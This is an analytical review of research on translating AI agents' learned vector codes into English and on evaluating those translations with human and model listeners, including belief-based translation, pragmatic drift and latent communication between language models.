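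The proof requires that some human strategy matches the agents' exactly. Otherwise the criterion returns the closest phrase, which may still be a poor match. The kind of game also seems to matter. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, which uses machine translation without any model of beliefs, found that agents' codes were easier to translate when the game gave them more varied things to describe. Harder games with little variety led to codes the study calls pragmatic.

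### Building the dictionary

The sums in the criterion cover every situation either player could be in, usually too many to compute, so Andreas and colleagues estimate them from samples. They draw a game situation at random, which fixes what the speaker and the listener see. They then keep the listener's view and draw other situations the speaker might have been in, which they call distractors. For the true situation and each distractor, they look up how likely an agent would be to send the vector and how likely a person would be to use the candidate phrase. From these likelihoods they compute two small belief distributions and the divergence between them. The phrase's score is the average divergence over many draws.

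The translator repeats this for every phrase on its list and keeps the one with the lowest score. A slide from the talk by Andreas and colleagues shows the search with four candidates: "going north" (0.5), "crossing the intersection" (2.3), "I'm done" (0.2) and "after you" (9.7). The translator would therefore translate the vector as "I'm done".

The likelihoods come from models, which limit what a translation can capture. For people, the researchers train a small network on transcripts to predict which common word or phrase a player would use in each situation. For agents, the likelihood is in principle part of the agent itself, but an agent's message also depends on its memory of earlier steps, which the formula leaves out. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the agent's messages from its current observation and the last message it received. This network cannot account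 for a message about something the agent saw three steps earlier. The researchers also add random noise to the messages, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each number, which helps because an exact list of 64 numbers would hardly ever occur twice.

The lists of phrases are short. For colours, the researchers use single words that occur at least five times in the data, and for birds, the 50 most frequent two-word phrases. For the driving game, they use every message that players sent more than three times. A vector that meant "at the north entrance, heading south and slowing down" could only be translated as the closest phrase on the list.

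The criterion also treats every message as a report of the speaker's situation. "After you" is a request, but under the criterion it matters only for what it reveals about where the speaker tends to be. The same is true of instructions such as "Turn Clockwise" in Cope and McBurney's trial.

### What close beliefs guarantee

Since the criterion never mentions the listener's actions, it might seem to give up on cooperation. Andreas and colleagues show that it does not, at least in a simplified game where the speaker sends one message, the listener takes one action, and the reward lies between 0 and 1. They assume a rational listener, one who picks the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If the divergence between the original message and its translation is at most *D*, then

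reward with translation ≥ reward with a shared language − √(2*D*)

The proof uses a simpler measure of the distance between two beliefs, the total variation distance δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected reward of any single action differs by at most δ between the two beliefs.

Let *u* be the best action for a listener who understands the original message, and *u*′ the action that a listener chooses after reading the translation. Under the translated belief, *u* looks at most δ worse than it does under the original belief. The listener chose *u*′, so *u*′ must look at least as good as *u* under the translated belief. Under the original belief, *u*′ is at most δ worse than it looked, so the total loss is at most 2δ. Pinsker's inequality limits δ to the square root of half the KL divergence,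 and Jensen's inequality extends this to averages over situations. This gives a bound of 2√(*D*/2) = √(2*D*).

With *D* = 0.02, the team can lose at most 0.2 of a possible reward of 1. With *D* = 0.5, it can lose the whole reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. In a game with two candidates, a listener who ignores the message already succeeds half the time, so the bound stops being useful at a much smaller *D*. If a team scores 1.00 with its own code, the bound guarantees no more than guessing would achieve once *D* reaches 0.125. In the lever game, the belief-based translation of "hexagon" has a divergence of 0.69, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out.

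*D* and the reward also cover different situations. *D* averages over situations in which speakers would plausibly send both messages, whereas the team collects its reward in every situation in which the agent sends its own. The proof treats these averages as equal, which holds if the listener's view is unrelated to the messages. Otherwise, a phrase may match the agent's message perfectly wherever both are in use but mislead the listener elsewhere, without increasing *D*. Andreas and colleagues present the result as a source of intuition about idealised games, and it is best read that way.

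The guarantee is that close beliefs protect the reward, but a full reward doesn't show that the beliefs are close. The listener picks only one action, so very different beliefs can lead to the same move. In the lever game, "few" earns the full reward even though the divergence is infinite. Anyone who wants to know about the listener's beliefs therefore has to test them separately.

### Guessing what the speaker saw

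Andreas and colleagues test whether a translation gives the listener true beliefs with a guessing game. The listener receives a translated message and two possible situations, and must say which one the speaker was in. In a reference game, this is the same as playing the game, so one score measures both beliefs and actions. They ran reference games with colour patches and bird photographs, using existing collections of human descriptions. In the driving game, the two situations are possible states of the other car.

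When an agent speaks, the listener is the model human, which evaluates a phrase by its words, regardless of their order. When a person speaks, the agent guesses. The table gives the share of correct guesses. The random translator picks any message that occurred in training, and the two columns on the right show pairs that needed no translation.

| Game | Direction | Random | Direct | Belief-based | Agents with their own code | People's English to model human |
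|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Colours | Person to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Birds | Agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Birds | Person to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Driving | Agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Driving | Person to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

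Belief-based translation did best in all six rows. In the reference games, it beat direct translation by 14 points for colours and 18 for birds when agents spoke, but by only 3 and 5 points when people spoke. Agents speaking to people is the direction that matters to someone trying to read a protocol. The translations are rough. For one colour message the five best candidates were "magenta", "hot", "rose", "violet" and "purple", and for another they were "olive", "puke", "pea", "grey" and "brown". One bird message came out as "large bird", "black wings" or "black crown", and the researchers infer from this that the agents tell birds apart by coarse features such as size and colour.

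With colours, the model human did slightly better on translated agent messages (0.86) than on people's own descriptions (0.83). Andreas and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had found a better strategy than people use and that translation preserved it. But part of the improvement may come from the translator. People describe the same colour in many ways, while the translator always picks the word that fits best according to a model of how people talk, so its vocabulary is more consistent. The difference is also only 0.03, and the researchers give no margin of error.

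The bound can also be compared with the actual losses in these scores. The success rate dropped from 0.95 to 0.75 when the bird agents' messages were translated into English. If the game met the conditions of the proof, a loss of 0.20 would imply a divergence of at least 0.02. The researchers do not report the divergences of their dictionaries, so it is unclear how close the bound comes to the actual losses.

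Half of the table depends on the model human. Andreas and colleagues report that it matched the judgements of real people 83 per cent of the time for colours, 77 per cent for birds and 77 per cent for driving, and conclude that it is a reasonably accurate proxy. But they describe no separate trial with human listeners, and the three figures are identical to the scores for people's English in the last column. The figures probably measure how often the model picked the situation that a human speaker had described. If so, the check used only people's own phrases and did not test how a person would interpret a translated one.

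The driving results are much weaker than the others. Two agents using their own code guessed correctly only 85 per cent of the time, partly because a message sent mid-journey may not identify a position. Belief-based translation reached 57 and 61 per cent, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Direct translation scored 45 per cent in both directions, no better than random phrases.

### Driving with a recorded person

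To test behaviour in the driving game, Andreas and colleagues paired the agent with recorded human drivers, which let them make the most of a small amount of human data. They had collected 382 games between pairs of online workers, on five road layouts drawn on an 8 × 8 grid, and held back 100 for testing. Each player had to send at least one message per game, of one to three words. They call the recorded driver a "deaf" model human because it cannot respond to the agent's messages. The scores for mixed pairs therefore measure only translation from English into the agents' code.

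| Pair | Reward | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, own code | 1.93 | 0.71 |
| Two people, English | not reported | 0.77 |
| Recorded person and agent, random translation | 1.35 | 0.64 |
| Recorded person and agent, direct translation | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Recorded person and agent, belief-based translation | 1.54 | 0.67 |

Completion rates barely separate the translators, but their ranking by reward bears on the dispute over beliefs. In the guessing game, an agent that received a person's words through the direct translator could not tell which of two situations the person was in (0.45). The belief-based translator scored 16 points higher, above chance. In the replayed driving games, the direct translator, working in the same direction, earned 1.49, more than random phrases and only 0.05 less than the belief-based translator. Judged by the driving rewards alone, the two translators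 would look almost equal.

This fits the argument that a translation can preserve reward while conveying little about the speaker. However, it is only one comparison, the rewards are based on at most 100 games, and there are no margins of error for either test. The direct translations may also have conveyed something useful that the guessing game did not measure, such as a hint about when to move.

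### Trying a message in other situations

The guessing game has its own weakness because, when the listener has only two candidates, a translation can be wrong in many respects and still point to the right one. Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, make the general point that any two players who always succeed at a game will agree on every answer in it, whatever their messages mean. If a scene contains one red triangle and several blue squares, "the red one" and "the triangle" pick out the same object. The difference appears only in another scene, such as one with a red circle.

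Andreas and Klein therefore kept the message and changed the scene. In their game, the speaker sees between 1 and 20 objects, some of them marked as targets, and the listener has to work out which ones are targets. A network learned to play both parts, passing 64 numbers from one half to the other, and never saw any language. People had written 4,170 descriptions for the same game, each paired with a logical formula, so a program could apply any description to any scene. Andreas and Klein gave the network's message from one scene to the listening half together with other scenes and recorded which objects it selected. They compared these choices with the objects that a typical human description of the original targets would pick out in the new scenes.

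The human description predicted the network's choice for 92 per cent of objects, compared with 50 per cent for coin flips and 74 per cent for a literal rule that selects only objects exactly matching one of the original targets. The human description predicted every choice in 63 per cent of scenes, and the literal rule did so in 27 per cent. Only 35 per cent of messages agreed with the human description in every scene tested, and Andreas and Klein count these messages as strong evidence of shared meaning. The other 65 per cent differed from the description in at least one scene, though many of them would pass a test confined to the original scene.

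The method also showed some structure in the code. The researchers looked for a fixed matrix that would negate a message when applied to its 64 numbers, as "not" negates a sentence in English. They estimated it from pairs of messages whose behaviour matched a description and its negation. With new messages, the listening half behaved as the negated description predicted for 97 per cent of objects, and it did so in every scene for 45 per cent of messages. Similar matrices for "and" and "or" gave the logically expected result for 90 and 92 per cent of objects, though the one for "or" did so in every scene for only 19 per cent of messages.

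A developer could add the same step to an interchange test by giving the listener the translated phrase and a scene the speaker never saw, then checking whether the listener selects what the original partner would have selected. This takes little effort when the listener is a model. The step requires a game in which messages still make sense after the scene changes. Descriptions of objects do, but "after you" might not if the junction has since cleared.

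### Language models that exchange vectors

The codes that Andreas and colleagues studied came from small networks trained from scratch. In some recent systems, language models also pass each other lists of numbers instead of text. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one model passes another its last hidden states, the internal vectors it would otherwise have turned into words. A small trained adapter rescales them, and the second model receives them along with its ordinary input. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that they avoid misunderstandings over terminology and background knowledge, but people need additional tools to read the messages. It reports that the field has settled on natural language where people need to oversee the work and vectors for the steps in between.

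Before translating such messages, one can test whether they have any effect. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) does this with measures adapted from emergent-communication research. It intervenes on a message at the point where one model's vectors enter the other and looks for an effect on the receiver. A positive result shows that the message has influence, but not what it means.

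The belief criterion could in principle supply the content, since it applies to any kind of message. It would require an estimate of how likely the sending model is to produce a given sequence of hidden states in each situation, a way to sample the situations, and records of what people say in them. Andreas and colleagues could list every situation in the driving game as positions, headings and goals on five small maps, but no such list exists for two language models working on an open-ended task.

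## The view that only live human partners can judge a translation

Andreas and colleagues report scores for their English translations only from a model fitted to human data, which is a serious gap if the aim is for people to understand agents. A translation is made for a reader, so on this view it is good only if that reader can use it, regardless of what the model does with the same words.

People have learned the words outside the game. A model fitted to driving transcripts can estimate how often players typed "careful" at each place on the map, but a person also knows why people say it and what they tend to do next. People also react to the messages. They ignore an adviser who has misled them twice, look around when an instruction makes no sense, and pick up a partner's habits. If people will do these things when they use the translator, a test that prevents them from doing so doesn't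 measure how well the translator will work in use.

### Strangers reading an agent's words

Lazaridou and colleagues ran an early trial of this kind. Their speaker spent half its training naming pictures with 100 English nouns and the other half playing the two-image game with regions cut from photographs in another collection. The two agents learned to play without errors. The researchers then took up to three image pairs for each symbol, 298 in all, and replaced the symbol with its noun. They collected ten answers per pair from people on a crowdsourcing site.

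People chose the right picture 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The speaker rarely had a suitable word to send. Descriptions of the pictures that people had written for an earlier game contained one of the 100 nouns for only 25 of the 298 pairs. The speaker sent "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people chose the sea. It sent "fence" for a patch of land, and eight out of ten chose correctly. No dictionary gives "sea" as a meaning of "dolphin", so the participants must have made the connection themselves. Supporters of live testing have this kind of ability in mind.

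The researchers selected only pairs in which the agent listener had chosen correctly, so in all 298 the symbols carried enough information for a listener that had learned the code. Nearly a third of the human answers were still wrong. It is hard to say how much of that loss came from the words, because the trial did not measure how well participants would have done with the descriptions that people had written for the same pictures. The word "dolphin" also helps a person choose between two pictures without telling them what is in either. Someone who had to guess the picture from the word alone would have expected an animal.

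### Learning a code without a dictionary

Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, had people learn an agent code by playing games. In the first game, a child is lost on a grid and a parent has 20 steps to find it. The child sends one of a small set of tokens to indicate where it is. Each participant played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, always with an agent as partner. The researchers recruited 106 people online and kept 76 after removing those who left early or failed an attention check.

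Half the participants used tokens called prototypes. Each prototype is a point in a space that the agents learned during training, and points close together usually stood for nearby parts of the grid. The other half used one-hot tokens, which are all equally different from one another. Both groups saw the tokens as numbered buttons on the same flat map, which the researchers drew from the positions of the prototypes. For participants with one-hot tokens, the meanings of the buttons were shuffled separately for each person.

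Teams with prototypes took 12.74 steps on average, and teams with one-hot tokens took 13.64. The difference came mainly from rounds in which the person was the child and had to choose a token (13.09 steps against 14.54). The kind of token made no significant difference when the person was the parent and had to interpret it. Karten and colleagues suggest that a human parent who receives a misleading token keeps exploring, whereas an agent parent does not. If they are right, people can also hide the faults of a code by reacting to what happens, because a resourceful listener does nearly as well with a poor message as with a good one.

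The researchers also looked for signs of learning and found that participants decided faster as the rounds went on. In the child role, this trend was stronger with prototypes (a correlation of −0.24 between round number and reaction time) than with one-hot tokens (−0.08). The researchers did not directly observe a matching improvement in the number of steps. The claim that people learn prototypes faster therefore rests on reaction times, which also fall as people get used to the buttons, though the comparison with one-hot tokens partly controls for this. Since the two groups saw the same layout, the benefit probably came from the prototype layout's resemblance to the grid. The researchers did some of the translating themselves when they drew that layout.

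Their second experiment used a junction where cars cannot see one another. Each participant drove among five to nine agents for 20 rounds. A program the researchers call a "ghost" agent translated the other cars' messages into warning triangles on the squares those cars might occupy. There were three versions of the agents: one had learned to send messages at every step, one at about half the steps and one at about 30 per cent of them. Of 142 recruits, 126 finished. The table also gives the success rates of all-agent teams at medium difficulty.

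| Share of steps with a message | Success, agents only | Success, person driving | Person's reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.9% | 74.6% | 1.12 s |
| About half | 94.7% | 80.1% | 0.98 s |
| About 30 per cent | 93.1% | 79.1% | 1.16 s |

The two success columns measure different things, so only the trends can be compared. Agents did slightly worse as messages became rarer, while people did better when the other cars sent fewer than the maximum. Karten and colleagues think constant messages overload people. A developer who tested only with agents would have chosen the version that sent the most messages, which was the worst for the human driver. This is good evidence for putting a person in the game, though the effect is only about five percentage points. The significance test (*p* = 0.026) also treats all 2,408 rounds as independent even though each person played many of them, so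 the result is less certain than it looks.

### Twenty rounds with one speaker

A person who works with an agent will hear from it more than once, and its messages may change as the two work together. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. Their speaker model already writes English, so they did not test a translator, but they did carefully control how people listened to a model over many rounds.

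The speaker is a version of Gemma, an open model from Google that accepts images and text. The researchers trained it on simulated games with a model listener. In each round they sampled four descriptions of the target, found the shortest one that led the listener to the right picture, and trained the speaker to prefer it to any description that was longer or had failed. They call this version "success+cost". A comparison version learned only to prefer descriptions that succeeded.

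In each round of the trial, a person read a description, clicked on one of four pictures, and found out whether it was the target. Each game had 20 rounds, with each picture as the target five times. Some games used photographs and others used tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names. Each participant played one game with the success+cost speaker and one with either the success-only speaker or a version of Gemma without either kind of game training, in random order and with different pictures. In total, 63 people played 126 photograph games and 60 people played 120 tangram games. For comparison, the researchers also collected 30 photograph games and 12 tangram games in which a person wrote the descriptions.

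With photographs, the success+cost speaker's descriptions became 41 per cent shorter over the game, while listeners' success rose by 15 or 16 per cent (the paper gives both figures). With tangrams, descriptions became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. The success-only speaker was more accurate but wrote much longer descriptions, which did not get shorter. In the last round for each picture, people answered the success+cost speaker faster than they answered either alternative. In the photograph games, people expressed no definite preference between the models, although their response times differed, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

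Human speakers differ enough to make a human ceiling uncertain. Of the 30 people who described photographs, 21 settled on consistent wording and 9 kept rephrasing, while the 12 tangram speakers split evenly. Listeners took longer to answer speakers who kept rephrasing, so how well a model compares with "a human speaker" depends on which kind of speaker happens to be in the sample. The 12 tangram games are too few to average this out.

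### People speaking to agents

People can also send the messages. In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) had 57 people describe photographs to an artificial listener, a network trained to write captions. The network calculates how likely each description would be as a caption for each of four pictures, and picks the picture with the highest value. After every round, the program adjusts the network so that the person's words become a more likely caption for the right picture and less likely for the other three.

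The researchers chose sets of four similar pictures that the network could hardly tell apart. Each game had 24 rounds, with each picture as the target six times. The network chose correctly 37 per cent of the time at first, when guessing would give 25 per cent, and 93 per cent of the time at the end. The upper benchmark came from 54 pairs of people who played the same game with each other and were nearly always right. In a separate trial, the researchers reversed the roles, and 53 people chose pictures from the network's descriptions, using easier sets. The network's captions became much shorter, for example from "a living room filled with lots of furniture" to "living room", while accuracy stayed high.

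*Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on compressed English sentences. It compresses each sentence to 2 numbers in one game and 32 in the other. The workshop paper appears in the proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues.

In one game, the agent lands a spacecraft while avoiding danger zones it cannot see. In the other, it drives on a road where other cars merge without warning. A scripted partner in each game tells the agent what it cannot see. With messages worded in ways that had not occurred in training, the agents earned an average reward of −3.36 in the landing game, compared with −7.40 without messages, and 18.17 in the merging game, compared with 13.98. The gains are roughly half a standard deviation in the landing game and a third in the merging game.

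The comparison includes a proper lower baseline and shows that the agents can use sentences they have not seen before, but no person took part. The scripted partner always knew the danger and reported it correctly, whereas Srikanth and colleagues note that messages in real teams may be noisy or deliberately misleading. A human partner might also give a warning too late or describe the danger from their own point of view. Rewording a correct message would not reproduce either problem.

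### When a rising score measures learning

In the trial by Hawkins and colleagues, one person first described a picture as having snow on the ground outside a window. From the third time that picture was the target, the person typed only "snow", and the network still understood. A stranger who joined at that point might not have understood, because the word relied on a history only this pair shared. The 93 per cent at the end of the game therefore measures the pair's performance after 24 rounds together, and is weak evidence of how well the network understands English.

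Learning on the listener's side alone can lift a worthless translation to a high score. Suppose a translator gives each of four pictures its own nonsense word and always uses the same word for the same picture. Each picture is the target once in every four rounds, and the listener is told the right answer after each round and remembers it. On the first round the listener guesses, and is right one time in four. The second word is new, so it must belong to one of the other three pictures, and the chance rises to one in three. It is one in two for the third word and a certainty for the fourth. Expected success in the first four rounds is

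1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.08 correct answers

From then on the listener knows all four words and is always right. The expected total over 24 rounds is 22.08, or 92 per cent, even though the translation conveys nothing to a newcomer. Real people forget and get distracted, so they would score less, but much of a published average could still come from learning during the game.

The example also shows that random words set too low a floor for a game with repeated targets. If the translator sent a random word each time, a listener who had not noticed the schedule would stay at 25 per cent, because there would be nothing to learn. A consistent but meaningless code is the fairer comparison. The one-hot condition in the lost-child game comes close to this, since participants learned tokens whose places on the map carried no information. A translator has to beat such a code early in the game to show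 that its words mean something to people.

The agent's learning is harder to isolate, because the person may be adapting at the same time. Hawkins and colleagues tried to isolate it by feeding the sentences people had typed to a copy of the network that never changed. This frozen copy stayed only slightly above chance throughout. They argue that it would have improved too if people had simply discovered phrases the original network could understand. They also found that the few people who changed their descriptions drastically did worse than those who kept them consistent.

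This makes it very likely that the improvement required the network to adapt. But the sentences came from people whose partner was improving. If their listener had kept failing, they might have tried other descriptions and found some that worked. The test with the frozen copy cannot show whether they would have, for the same reason that a recorded driver cannot correct a misunderstanding. The researchers call for a live comparison with a network that does not adapt.

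Both sides could also adapt in Vaduguru and colleagues' game, since the speaker's input included all the earlier rounds and the listener's guesses. The researchers compared response times only in the last round for each picture, when every listener knew the pictures well, so familiarity cannot explain why people answered one speaker faster than another. The comparison still favours speakers that build a shared history, because the success+cost speaker learned to do so.

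Someone who will work with the same agent for a year may reasonably prefer a code that takes an hour to learn and is then quick to use over one that is clear at once but long-winded. For that person, how quickly performance improves matters more than how good it is at first. Combining the two in a single average is a problem because the same average could come from a translation that people understand immediately or from a set of arbitrary signs that they memorise quickly.

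### Controls and their costs

The simplest control is to score only the first round, before anyone has had feedback, but this discards most of the data. The 57 people who played with the network of Hawkins and colleagues produced 1,368 rounds, of which only 57 were first rounds. If one translator leads people to the right picture 60 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, a researcher scoring one round per person would need about 350 people per translator to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

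A cheaper way is to ask each person about many different pictures and never reveal the answers, much as Lazaridou and colleagues did. But a person who gets no feedback can't react to the partner, and those reactions were half the reason for using people. Reporting first-round and later scores separately keeps both kinds of evidence, because the first-round score is closer to a judgement of the translation and the later scores show how well people use it with practice.

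Fresh participants serve a similar purpose by showing whether a code works for anyone besides the partner who helped shape it. After pairs of agents had learned to earn full reward, Kondylidis and colleagues added a third agent, and the groups whose members had settled on mismatched interpretations could not adapt to the newcomer. An agent that has adapted to one person needs the same check. When Hawkins and colleagues removed the part of their method that keeps the network close to its original state, adapting to one set of pictures lowered the network's accuracy on other people's descriptions of other pictures by 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the full method. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT model's messages on 15 people who were new to its code, and they did worse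 than a GPT listener did with the same messages.

It takes effort to ensure that participants have not played before. A fault in the website that Vaduguru and colleagues used for games between people let some participants rejoin, so the researchers discarded every game in which either player had already played. After they also excluded abandoned games, 30 photograph games remained from 74 recruits. Games with human speakers, which were used to measure the ceiling, cost $3.00 in pay for each of the two players, four times the $1.50 total for a game with a model speaker.

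Blinding participants to their partner's identity controls for their expectations about that partner. Hawkins and colleagues told participants that they were playing with an artificial agent that was learning how they talked. This may have encouraged some to speak more consistently than they would with a person, and the researchers cite studies in which such expectations changed how people adapted. Vaduguru and colleagues called their models the blue, yellow and orange robots. This hid which model was which, though each kept the same colour throughout, and participants still knew they were playing with machines. Hiding that too would require replies to take as long as a person's. Hawkins and colleagues' network took 5 to 10 seconds to reply, while Vaduguru and colleagues' models replied faster than people typing.

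When each person plays with several senders in one session, differences between people don't distort the comparison, because a quick or careless participant affects every sender's score. Vaduguru and colleagues had people play whole games with each sender in random order, while Cope and McBurney switched senders at random between rounds. Whole games let people get used to each partner, but people start the second game with practice from the first. A random order spreads that advantage evenly between the senders but doesn't remove it, and anyone who leaves halfway has to be excluded.

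Switching senders every round hides the sender better, but it gives the listener little chance to learn any one sender's habits, and the listener may wrongly assume that two senders mean the same thing by a word. This matters little for "Turn Clockwise", which everybody understands the same way, but more for translators that might both send "careful", one when a car is approaching the junction and the other when it has already stopped there. A listener who learns the word from the first translator would misunderstand the second, lowering the second translator's score.

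## Whether a model listener can stand in for a human one

Careful human trials are expensive. For *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) recruited 586 participants, at an average of $19.67 an hour, to judge descriptions of 800 pictures written by people and by nine versions of a speaker model. They ran a model listener on all 5,270 pictures in the same test sets. Using a model matters even more in training, because each speaker learned from about 64,000 descriptions and every description needed a listener's response. People took about eight seconds to find the object an untrained speaker was describing, so one training run with human listeners would have taken about 146 hours. Unlike people, a model also does not learn a code during a test, unless someone trains it further or shows it earlier rounds.

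How closely a model listener has to agree with human ones depends on its use. A model that always scored ten points below people could still be used to choose between two translators, but a safety reviewer could not rely on its scores to judge how much of a protocol people can now read. A model that matched people's average success but failed on different messages would not be much help in finding mistranslations.

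### Four kinds of model listener

| Listener | What it learned from | Main risk as a substitute for people |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | Playing the game with the speaker under test | It may understand private meanings that nobody else knows |
| Fixed | Human language, before the test | It may respond confidently to messages that mean nothing to people |
| Fitted to human data | Records of what people did in similar situations | It may resemble people only in the situations on record |
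| General language model | Very large amounts of text, often with images | It may read much better or worse than people, or share the speaker's habits |

The kinds overlap, since a general language model with no further training is also a fixed listener. The model human of Andreas and colleagues, which had agreement rates of 77 to 83 per cent on people's own phrases, is an example of the third kind, and the GPT-4 teammates in the LangGround trials are examples of the fourth.

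Most experiments that compare model listeners with people involve no translator. The speaker writes English, or something close to it, and the listener acts on the words. A listener does the same job when it reads a translation, so evidence about whether it reads as people do carries over, but evidence about how messages go wrong does so only in part. A speaker's English drifts when training rewards it for whatever a listener happens to accept, and a translator faces the same pressure only if someone trains or selects it by a listener's score. Andreas and colleagues chose each phrase in their dictionary by comparing beliefs, so it is less prone to this drift.

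### The same messages, three listeners

The clearest comparison is in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), which tested the same speakers' messages on co-trained listeners, a fixed listener and people. In its game, the speaker saw two computer-generated scenes about two characters, Mike and Jenny, and had to tell the listener which was the target. Each scene had several captions written by people. The scores below come from 1,000 pairs of scenes that the researchers chose because they were similar.

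Each co-trained listener learned alongside one speaker. The fixed listener learned beforehand from human captions that shared few words with the other picture's captions, and then stayed the same. The researchers collected 400 human judgements per speaker, mixing several speakers' messages in each session so that participants could not get used to one speaker's habits.

The speakers differed in how much English they had learned and how far the game could change it. One had no English and learned only from the reward, sending up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100. Another, the captioner, learned only to describe pictures and ignored the second picture. The multi-task speaker learned captioning and the game together. In the re-ranking speakers, a captioner that no longer changes proposes 20 captions and a small extra network learns from the reward which one to send. The "noisy-channel"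 version of this network prefers captions *s* with a high value of

*P*(listener picks the target | *s*) × *P*(*s* | target picture)

The first factor is the speaker's own estimate of how a listener would respond, and the second is how likely the captioner is to write *s* for the target. The "product-of-experts" version instead learns to score a caption directly from its words and the two pictures.

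| Speaker | Co-trained listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code, no English | 0.98 | not tested | 0.50 |
| Captioner | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Captioner retrained on the reward alone | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Multi-task speaker | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Re-ranking, product of experts | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Re-ranking, noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| A human caption, chosen at random | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
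| The most distinctive human caption | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The invented code did best with its co-trained listener, but people could only guess at its meaning. Co-trained listeners' scores didn't help in choosing among the other speakers either. Across the thirteen speakers scored by all three listeners, including variants not shown here, the published figures give a correlation with people's success of about −0.19 for the co-trained listeners and 0.84 for the fixed listener.

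The fixed listener still made systematic errors. Four of the thirteen speakers sent captions that people had written, and the fixed listener scored 5 to 9 points lower than human listeners with each of them. It also reversed one large difference between speakers. It scored 0.77 with a reward-trained captioner that a penalty kept close to its original English and 0.72 with random human captions, whereas people scored 0.69 with the captioner and 0.81 with the human captions. Perhaps because it had learned only from distinctive captions, it understood ordinary English less well than people do.

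People scored slightly higher than the co-trained listener with the noisy-channel speaker. The reward could change only which caption this speaker chose, not how it wrote captions. But this restriction does not guarantee similar scores, because the product-of-experts speaker had the same restriction and its co-trained listener scored 11 points above people.

### Private meanings in true sentences

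Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a speaker's messages can drift away from human language, including structural and semantic drift. Structural drift is a loss of grammar. After training on the reward alone, the captioner produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. A language model not trained on the game can detect this because it assigns such sentences extremely low probability. In semantic drift, the sentence is fluent but wrong about the picture, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. A model that scores captions against pictures can detect some of these errors, as can counting the words a message shares with human captions.

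Pragmatic drift is harder to detect because the sentence is fluent and true, but the speaker and its listener use it to convey something a person would not take it to mean. To isolate this drift, the researchers built a product-of-experts speaker that could send only captions people had written for the target picture, so every message was grammatical and accurate. They then used the reward to train progressively more of the two networks.

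| What the reward could change | Co-trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Also how the speaker processes pictures | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Also how the listener processes pictures | 0.96 | 0.88 |

In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The human listener could only guess, but the co-trained listener chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the agents may have taken the sentence to mean that Mike has a yellow hat, or something about the brightness of the picture. Because the speaker has up to five captions to choose from, its choice can carry information regardless of what the captions mean. For example, two agents could use a caption that mentions clothing to signal that the target is the darker picture.

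The 4-point drop among people might be due to chance, if each score again rests on 400 judgements. The more telling result is that the co-trained listener gained 8 points over the same three steps while people gained nothing. The messages were all correct English sentences, so checking the translations for fluency and accuracy would miss the problem.

The researchers measure pragmatic drift as the co-trained listener's success minus people's success, and acknowledge that this is only a proxy. The difference also depends on how well the listener understands English. With random human captions, which involve no trained speaker, people scored 7 points above the co-trained listener, probably because the network understood English less well. A small gap could therefore mean that the agents have no private meanings, or that they have some, which make up for the listener's weaker English.

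### When the listener is also the teacher

In a further experiment, the researchers retrained four speakers using rewards from the fixed listener, then tested them again with that listener and with people.

| Speaker | Fixed listener, before | People, before | Fixed listener, after | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained captioner, kept close to English | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
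| Multi-task speaker | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Re-ranking, product of experts | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Re-ranking, noisy channel | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Compared with training with a co-trained listener, retraining speakers with the fixed listener raised their success with it by about 7 points on average and their success with people by about 2. Success with the fixed listener had matched human success exactly for the multi-task speaker, but after the retraining it was 12 points higher. The fixed listener reliably predicted human success only when speakers had not been trained to succeed with it.

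Retraining the speakers with the fixed listener still helped. People understood three of the four speakers better afterward, and the product-of-experts speaker improved by 5 points. But the gain in the listener's own score does not show how much a speaker has improved, so a developer who uses a model listener to train or select a translator needs to evaluate the result another way.

### Why confident listeners are easy to exploit

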